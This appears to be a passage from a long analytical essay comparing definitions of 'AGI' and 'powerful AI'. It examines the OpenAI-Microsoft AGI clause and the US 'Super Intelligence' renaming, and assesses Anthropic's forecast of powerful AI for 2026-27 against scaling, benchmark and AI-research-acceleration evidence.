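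Toner recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world radically make more vivid predictions, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She quotes Cotra's complaint that phrases like "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different people. Tenfold energy growth would be unmistakable. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and four years of such growth would take that above the total power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The prediction is a good way to explain how large a change someone expects, but a government that waited for it to come true would be far too late to prepare. A threshold for planning has to come earlier, when the evidence is less clear.

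### Six traps for researchers

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

The "illusion of consensus" arises when a shared word makes people think they agree about what they are trying to build. Researchers argue productively about privacy and fairness because they know that the meaning of these words is disputed. "Powerful AI" is less likely to create this illusion, because readers can look up Amodei's list. They can still be misled, since the version that Anthropic sent to the White House in 2025 is considerably easier to meet.

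Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute, a problem they call "supercharging bad science". They give the example of researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this is what imagination means in people. They also criticise researchers who find something interesting while exploring their data and then present it as the result of a planned test. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is open to the same mistakes, because a company can choose which tests of intelligence count after seeing the results. The requirement for millions of copies is less open to them, because an engineer could calculate how many copies the hardware can run and show that there are too few.

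"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice as purely technical when it depends on what people think is important. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" leaves out unpaid care for an elderly parent. Amodei's list of relevant fields omits teaching and nursing. The omission makes sense in an essay largely about scientific progress, but it is still a judgement about which abilities matter.

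A "goal lottery" occurs when a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck rather than because it is worthwhile. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite deep learning, the method behind today's language models, which most researchers neglected for decades while industry backed an approach called expert systems. They also count definitions of AGI based on economic value and the habit of pursuing top scores on popular benchmarks as examples. Anthropic also has a financial interest in powerful AI, but Amodei gives reasons for wanting it, such as curing diseases, that readers can assess separately.

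They name "generality debt" after technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that create extra work for its developers later. Developers who promise that a system will do everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Engineers usually test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system meant for every purpose has no standard conditions. The paper also lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling a variety of tasks to coping with data that the system never saw in training. Amodei's definition avoids the word "general" but has the same problem, because it covers anything a person can do remotely.

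"Normalized exclusion" means leaving the people who will live with a technology, and experts from other disciplines, out of decisions about its goals. The term "powerful AI" is as open to this criticism as "AGI" is, because the chief executive of one company wrote its definition.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue many of them instead of one, and involve more people in choosing them. They accept that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and credit Morris and colleagues with progress in that direction. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word now has so much cultural significance that it will encourage hype however carefully someone defines it. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose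 "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, although they point out that researchers already have established methods for testing whether a technology meets its users' needs.

The argument is strongest against AGI as a goal. A forecaster can use a threshold without wanting anyone to reach it. Amodei's essay mostly uses "powerful AI" this way, as an assumption about the future. But Anthropic is also trying to build powerful AI, so the criticism of goals applies more to the company than to the forecast.

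### Whether general intelligence exists

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the philosopher Shannon Vallor raise the more basic objection that general intelligence is not a real property. If they are right, no test can measure how much of it a machine has.

The best reason to believe in general intelligence is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which a single underlying ability would explain. But, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is. Even if people do have such an ability, machines may not. A person who runs fast is probably also a better swimmer than average, but a car is faster than any runner and can't swim. Similarly, on the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new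 memories, a combination that would be extremely unusual in a healthy adult.

This objection is strongest against definitions that treat intelligence as one quantity. It is weak against the definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on the kinds of work a system can do, not on why it can do them. Amodei's definition is in between. It requires a model to be superior in "pure intelligence", but he could choose a list of tasks to replace that phrase and keep the rest.

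### The case for a named level

A threshold can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to anything in nature. In many countries people legally become adults at 18, although nothing special happens to their minds on that birthday. The law has to draw a line somewhere, and this one works because anyone can check a date of birth. So defenders of "AGI" or "powerful AI" have to show that people can tell when a system has crossed the threshold, but they don't have to prove that general intelligence exists.

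Named levels can also help people plan. Morris and colleagues compare their scale of AGI with the levels of driving automation, which separate a car that helps an attentive driver from one that drives itself. A regulator can require someone to watch the road only in the first car. Similarly, a government could decide in advance what security a company needs before it trains a model at a given level, which is difficult if officials agree only that AI is "getting better".

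The case for a combined threshold such as Amodei's depends on how its parts interact. Neither a single copy of a brilliant model nor a million copies of a mediocre one will transform medicine. Someone planning for a sudden increase in scientific research needs to know when intelligence, autonomy and large numbers of copies will be available together, which can't be read directly from separate milestones for each.

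A list also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose one person thinks a model is powerful AI and another thinks it can't finish a week's work without help. They can agree on some week-long tasks and a success rate, then test the model. If they were arguing about AGI, they might first have to find out whether either of them thinks AGI requires working alone for a week.

The combined threshold's usefulness depends on whether the properties arrive close together. Amodei believes that models are advancing fairly evenly in every dimension, in which case the last property would arrive soon after the others. If Toner is right about jaggedness, they could arrive years apart. A government that waited for all the properties would then miss dangers that require only some of them. For example, a model might be able to help design a biological weapon long before it could write a good novel or run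 as millions of copies. In that case, it would be better to keep the list and plan separately for each item.

### Does "powerful AI" avoid the faults of "AGI"?

Amodei objected that "AGI" was imprecise and had accumulated hype. His own definition is more precise than most because it specifies how long the AI must work alone and how many copies of it must run. But it also has serious gaps. For example, it gives no success rate, and it is inconsistent about whether the AI must excel in "most relevant fields" or match the most capable humans at everything. These gaps matter little in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he mainly asks what would happen if such AI existed, but much more when he predicts the year it will arrive, because a forecast needs conditions for deciding whether it came true.

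The term "powerful AI" is fairly free of hype. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues blame much of the excitement about AGI on the words "intelligence" and "generality", which raise hopes of something useful for countless needs, and "powerful AI" plays down both. But the phrase that caught on was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a more exciting image than "artificial general intelligence" and puts the emphasis back on intelligence. Anthropic kept the phrase in its White House submission even after dropping the requirement for many copies, so by then it was a slogan that no longer depended on the definition.

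A replacement term may also pick up the reputation of the old one. Goertzel adopted "AGI" partly to avoid the associations of "strong AI", and within about twenty years Amodei wanted to avoid those of "AGI". Any name for a technology that could make its owners extremely rich is likely to attract hype, so "powerful AI" will probably avoid those associations only for a while. Amodei's list of properties is a more lasting improvement than the new name, provided that people quote it.

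### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For nearly seven years, a good deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026) traces several changes to the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

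| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI existed | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's charter offered a definition but no test | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, according to press reports | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
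| April 2026 | No test | Nothing in the published terms |

The $100 billion was the maximum profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. It gave the lawyers a specific figure to use, but it measured something very different from what the charter defined. A system that sold advertisements extremely well could pass, while one that found cures for many diseases could fail if OpenAI gave them away. Competition would also affect the result, since a rival with an equally good model would push down prices and profits without making OpenAI's model less capable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the profit test a stark departure from OpenAI's public definition.

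The October 2025 terms went back to expert judgement. OpenAI explained that Microsoft would receive its share of revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, which explains why neither company could be the judge. The panel would have had to choose among definitions that researchers have argued about for years, and a great deal of money would have depended on its choice.

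In April 2026 the companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both announced that Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI, and Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the clause is gone. When Brockman said about four months later that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, no payment under these terms depended on whether he was right. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel.

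A similar clause about powerful AI would have been partly easier to apply, because the companies could have counted copies of the model and timed its tasks. They would still have needed a panel to decide whether the model was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. A fixed date suited the two companies better than either term, because they wanted to know how long their payments would last.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

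When Toner recommended "superintelligence" as a name for AI far beyond today's, she thought the term was still distant enough from existing systems to be useful. In September 2026 the US government began using it for existing systems, under an executive order that President Trump signed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications. An agency that follows the order literally will use the term even for simple AI, such as a program that sorts its mail.

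A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president's new name for AI was already a technical term. The timing made the confusion worse, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence six days before the order. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as limited to one type of AI. Anyone who hears about it and knows only the government's new vocabulary could reasonably think that Sanders and Casar want to outlaw all AI.

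The order has so far left existing legal definitions unchanged, but it creates a terminology problem for people who manage compliance with AI rules (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The definitions could still change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The deadline fell on 28 November.

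Trump and six AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. How much the companies have promised depends on what "Super Intelligence" means. If it means what it does in the executive order, the accord applies to products they already sell. If it has Bostrom's meaning, an intellect far beyond humans, they could sign without changing how they handle any weaker system.

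Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. The force's scope is as unclear from its name as the accord's is. A legal definition that covers all AI would make "Super Intelligence" a synonym for a term already in federal law. A narrower definition would leave agencies without an approved name for other AI, including most of the AI they use.

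## The argument for expecting powerful AI in 2026 or 2027

Amodei first made the forecast in October 2024, when he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and added that there were also ways it could take "much longer". Because this statement described only a possibility, nothing that happens in 2026 can prove it wrong. Over the next 20 months he and Anthropic restated the forecast several times, at first with more confidence and then with later dates.

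### How the forecast changed

| Date | Where | Wording | Period it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
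| January 2026 | Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | January 2027 to January 2028, or later |
| February 2026 | Interview with Patel | A "50/50" hunch of one to two years, maybe one to three | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| June 2026 | Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely" if scaling laws continue "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

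In March 2025, Anthropic began to describe the forecast as an expectation rather than a possibility, on the web page that summarised its submission for the public. The submission still used the word "could", but the page used "we expect" and attributed this to Amodei's essay. Redwood Research pointed out that the essay contains only the weaker statement. The submission does include one stronger sentence, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In September 2025, Jack Clark confirmed that the company still held something like the web page's forecast.

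Amodei has also remembered his own forecast as firmer than it was. He told Patel that in 2024 he had written "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

Meanwhile, the forecast date moved later. The earliest date Amodei suggested was 15 months away in October 2024 (the start of 2026) and a year away in June 2026, so the wait shortened by about three months in 20. Amodei argues that AI is moving along a predictable curve towards a known level, which implies that the wait should get shorter as time passes. A constant wait would be consistent with a different view, that a breakthrough is equally likely in any month.

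### The odds Amodei gave

Patel asked Amodei why he thought a country of geniuses was one year away and not ten. Amodei put 90 percent on its arrival within ten years. He assigned half of the remaining 10 percent to events that would delay AI development, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and half to the possibility that models never fully master work that is hard to check. Later in the conversation he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". He claimed only a 50/50 hunch for the shorter forecast.

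If there is a 50 percent chance of powerful AI within two years, the chance within one year must be lower, about 25 percent if the probability is spread evenly. So by February 2026, "we expect" no longer fairly described what Amodei believed about early 2027, although he didn't correct Patel, who had just quoted the company's forecast to him.

Patel also compared the forecast with Anthropic's spending. A company that expects to have millions of Nobel-level workers soon should want the largest data centre it can get, because their work would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei, however, had been stressing how responsibly Anthropic bought compute. He answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to decide at the start of 2026 how much compute to have in 2027. If he ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He was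 fairly sure about the technology but thought the revenue might follow one, two or even five years later. His answer is coherent, but it makes Anthropic's orders poor evidence of how firmly he believes in the date, since a cautious company with a much later forecast could have placed the same orders.

### The scaling argument

In January 2026, Amodei gave a short argument for expecting powerful AI soon, though he wrote that the question of timing deserved its own essay. AI has improved steadily as developers have added compute and training tasks, and this will probably continue. It is improving at essentially every measurable cognitive skill, so a few more years of progress should make it better than humans at nearly everything. AI is also now helping to build its successors, so powerful AI should arrive sooner than past progress suggests.

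He has held the core of this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel, AI progress depends on the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that a model can keep getting better at, and some engineering to keep the calculations stable, and very little on clever techniques. He said that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern as pre-training. In mathematics contests, for example, a model's score is "log-linear" in the length of training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of training raised a score from 40 to 60, going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours would raise it to about 80.

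A law of this kind relates performance to developers' inputs and contains no dates. To derive a date of 2026 or 2027 from it, Amodei also has to assume how quickly developers will increase those inputs and which score corresponds to powerful AI.

### Whether progress has been steady

Scaling laws were first about pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, which companies rarely publish. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

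OpenAI released its own record of losses in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for deciding how fast AI companies should proceed. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

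Pretraining loss has fallen unevenly across OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but differed little from it in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer.

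Amodei's claim was about capabilities, though, and those kept rising. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also compared several curves with the data and found that two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

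So progress has been continuous, but its speed has changed, and the change coincided with a new way of training. Amodei can fit this into his hypothesis, because reinforcement learning is another way to turn compute into ability, but it still weakens the argument from steady progress. Anyone who had extended the 2023 trend would have forecast slower progress than followed, and could not have known that a second training method was about to take over from the first.

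### Whether progress will continue

OpenAI's record is good evidence against the frequent prediction that scaling is about to stop working. One reader of Redwood Research's article, for example, commented that he expected progress to level off by the end of 2025 without another breakthrough in architecture. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's record as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pre-training still produces gains.

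It is less clear how long the fast decline in loss will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years' worth of ordinary research all at once. Greg Brockman had similarly described the model OpenAI finished in about March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and the timing matches the bend in METR's graph. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how it divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

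The forecast date depends heavily on which explanation is right. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach that range in five or six months at the rate since February 2026, or in about three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right, the best guide is probably the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, which gives a year and a half to two years.

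Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. While it takes up 1 percent of a company's training budget, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9 percent. Once it takes up half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Part of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore have come from a cheap increase in reinforcement learning that companies can't repeat.

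More compute may not be the only cause of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who thinks that a very large part of it comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, better methods may matter more than Amodei's hypothesis allows. They would also make the future harder to predict, because a company can't plan the discovery of a better method the way it can plan a purchase of chips.

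The time horizon tracks only results, so using it doesn't require settling what causes them. If the horizon starts at METR's estimate of about a working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would manage tasks of a month by about June 2027 and tasks of a working year by about July 2028. Those dates fit Amodei's June 2026 wording well but fit "late 2026 or early 2027" badly.

Amodei's own proposal to slow AI development is now a reason to expect a delay. In September 2026 he suggested that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety research can catch up. He hoped this might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In his earlier argument, he assumed that developers would go as fast as they could.

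### Whether measured gains carry over to the definition

Lower loss and higher benchmark scores matter to the forecast only if they lead to the abilities Amodei listed. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who said about OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody can tell from the graph at what level of loss a model will outdo Nobel Prize winners in biology.

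Loss fell much faster from early 2026, but the ECI and METR's own capability index show no such acceleration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In December METR suggested another explanation, reported in Swedish by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, which a test of predicting text wouldn't measure. A model can be very good at predicting the next word and still make poor use of the thousands of words of reasoning that a hard problem requires. This is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat the faster fall in OpenAI's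 loss as a sevenfold acceleration towards powerful AI.

Benchmarks also overstate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. On that basis, a model with an estimated time horizon of 33 hours could reliably complete tasks of only about one hour in OpenAI's real research work.

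If a gap of that size stays constant, it only postpones the forecast date. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI needs five doublings, or about 18 months, to make up a factor of 33. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is more damaging to the forecast. OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If benchmark tasks keep getting easier for models faster than real tasks do, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

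Amodei's answer to this doubt is that varied training will produce general ability, as it did with GPT-2. Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on checkable tasks showed that he lacked faith in this, since people learn both checkable and uncheckable tasks. Amodei replied that models were already applying what they learned from checkable tasks to other tasks. He conceded that this transfer might stop partway, leaving models unable to do some work that is harder to check. That would disappoint him, and it would also keep a model from meeting his definition of powerful AI, which includes fields such as biology and writing.

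### AI's part in building AI

The last step in Amodei's argument would make up for weaknesses in the others. If AI speeds up AI research, progress will be faster than past trends suggest, and a method that stops working can be replaced sooner with a better one.

Amodei's own estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development have risen quickly. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was "already substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work and might be one to two years from building the next generation by itself. Weeks later he gave Patel a more modest figure, an overall speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If the remaining work would otherwise take two years, that saves only three or four months. In June, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote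 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He now gave this as a reason for slowing down.

Patel asked why no company had used the best coding model to pull permanently ahead if these models help so much. The leading laboratories seemed to just keep changing places. Amodei said a 5 percent advantage had been too small to notice and that the effect was just beginning to matter. He also admitted that Anthropic couldn't entirely prevent competitors from using its models.

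Much of the early evidence came from employees' own estimates. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a summary of an Anthropic document from early 2026 in which heavy users put their speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of over three. One commenter replied, "I basically just don't believe it", because programmers in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. But METR did not conclude that the effect was small, and the title of another of its 2026 notes describes an uplift of more than two times for Anthropic's researchers as "plausible".

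METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic and published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a specialist, writes that at face value AI is already speeding up research much more than he had realised, and that this help is also growing faster. He considers this strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner.

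Davidson is less sure that AI will then improve itself faster and faster, which depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a gain of one unit lets AI find another half a unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on, the gains dwindle and add up to only two units. If each unit leads to more than one further unit, progress accelerates until something else, such as chips, becomes scarce. AI could therefore speed up research considerably, and make powerful AI arrive sooner, without setting off this kind of acceleration.

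In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Naam's comparison is a reason for caution, because the research tasks that models reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark scores suggest. A model that can do only short tasks may still save researchers a good deal of time, but people have to divide up the work, check it and combine the results, which limits how much the whole project speeds up.

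The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, he observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. If large-scale training in reasoning caused the first change, it may also have caused the second, with Anthropic starting later. Each company would then have had one acceleration from a new method, and neither would yet show much effect from AI doing research.

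This fits *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, in which Todd judged in the spring that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. It doesn't explain METR's findings at Anthropic in October, or the change that Amodei dates to the summer. By late 2026 AI was very probably speeding up research at one leading company, but it was still unclear whether it was doing so across the industry.

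### Greenblatt's test of the forecast

A November 2025 Redwood Research article by Ryan Greenblatt tries to make the forecast checkable. His main criterion for powerful AI is that it could take over AI research and development with virtually no human help. He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, or more charitably the first six. He will consider the forecast false if, at the start of July 2027, AI is still obviously incapable of taking over AI research and development and of doing the other kinds of work he infers from the definition.

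Anthropic never gave a probability for its date, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50 percent. His own figure was 6 percent, which he still called high enough to be very concerning. He thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years. He also warned against concluding too much from one failed forecast, because an event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time.

Anthropic had made few predictions that anyone could check sooner. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged that the 90 percent prediction hadn't come true. Amodei later told Patel that it had, "at least at some places", a qualification he hadn't made originally. Greenblatt also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's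 engineers added to its software in autumn 2025, but they reported working only 20 to 40 percent faster.

He therefore worked out what would have to happen in the intervening months. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research, and placed the arrival of powerful AI at September 2027 in that scenario. He judged that the real world in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months had to fit into the 17 months between October 2025 and March 2027, so he shortened every interval to about 60 percent of its length.

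Greenblatt counts an engineer as "three times as productive" if AI's help is worth as much to the company as having that engineer do everything, including meetings, three times as fast. His task lengths refer to randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company. He guessed that these tasks were hard enough to make AI's time horizons half as long as METR's figures.

| Date | What the forecast required | Outcome by December 2026 |
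|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as productive; AI completes most tasks that take a day; people write very little code by hand | Nearly reached: heavy users at Anthropic reported a median of 2 times, and METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 converts to about 6 |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as productive; AI completes most two-week tasks | Missed on task length: even in November, a working week on METR's tasks converted to half a week |
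| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as productive; AI completes most tasks that take many months, and 90 percent of those that take a few weeks | Missed by a wide margin on task length |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering, much faster than people | Not reached: in November Davidson still placed full automation of AI research in the future, and Naam found models far weaker on real work than on benchmarks |
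| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The productivity figures are weaker evidence than the task-length figures because they rely on employees' self-reports. The conversion from METR's tasks is also a guess, and Naam's comparison suggests it may be too generous. With those reservations, AI in November 2026 was roughly at the level the timeline had forecast for April, about seven months behind.

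Greenblatt's own forecast was also wrong, but it underestimated progress. He expected December 2026 to resemble his March 2026 milestone, with engineers about 1.75 times as productive and AI completing tasks of nearly a day. The trend he relied on implied a METR time horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was close to that by February, and the best models had reached about 40 hours by November, so his estimate was too low by a factor of two or three. The timeline he derived for Anthropic was too high by a factor of 20 or more, if "many months" means at least three.

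He had considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend predicted. Companies might learn to scale up reinforcement learning, the trend might start to curve upwards, or someone might make a breakthrough of the kind he expected about once a decade. He was most sympathetic to the simpler argument that AI agents had gone from almost useless at software engineering to fairly good at it in 18 months, so another 18 might be enough to automate it. The faster growth of 2026 supports those who distrusted his trend, but it is not fast enough to meet the forecast date.

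His other reasons for doubt have held up better. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best ones at the hardest tasks. He also expected models to lack many minor but essential skills, which is one possible explanation for the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work. And engineering is only part of research. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent. Amdahl's law gives that figure if engineering takes up a little under half of research time.

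Greenblatt wrote down in advance what he and Anthropic should conclude from different outcomes. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would move his forecasts for powerful AI earlier, and Anthropic should probably move its forecasts later. Progress in 2026 fell within that range. He also asked Anthropic to say so openly if its prediction fails.

By his rule, the forecast stays open until July 2027, but he gave a reason to think it will fail. He thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027 even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, because it might take another one to four years. With a few weeks of 2026 left, there was no sign that any company had fully automated engineering.

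## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

Greenblatt had to decide what powerful AI would be able to do before he could judge Anthropic's forecast. Most other forecasts of advanced AI are about different milestones, such as machines that can do every job, a system that passes a set of tests, or AI that replaces a company's researchers. Two people can expect the same future and still give dates decades apart because they are forecasting different events in it.

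### Every task or every occupation

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They emailed about 18,500 working addresses in October 2023, offered $50 for taking part, and got a 15 percent response rate. A journal published the final version in October 2025.

Each researcher answered a random selection of the questions. Of these researchers, 1,714 estimated the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The date of full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was estimated by 774. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption by employers, and to ignore work where being human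 is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Each person gave three dates, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average reached 50 percent, along with results from two earlier surveys. The date for full automation from the 2016 survey is taken from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put it 122 years away.

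| Year of survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid.

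Some people may also have thought of physical work only when the question was about occupations. Their answers about which occupations would be automated last don't support this very well, since the largest group named jobs in computing and mathematics, and the next largest named jobs in science.

Writers can easily lose track of which definition a date belongs to. Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions said the opposite. Elsewhere they connect the 69-year gap with a much weaker definition of HLMI, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Language models wrote most of their report's text, and the researchers say they had to correct drafts that confused distinct concepts.

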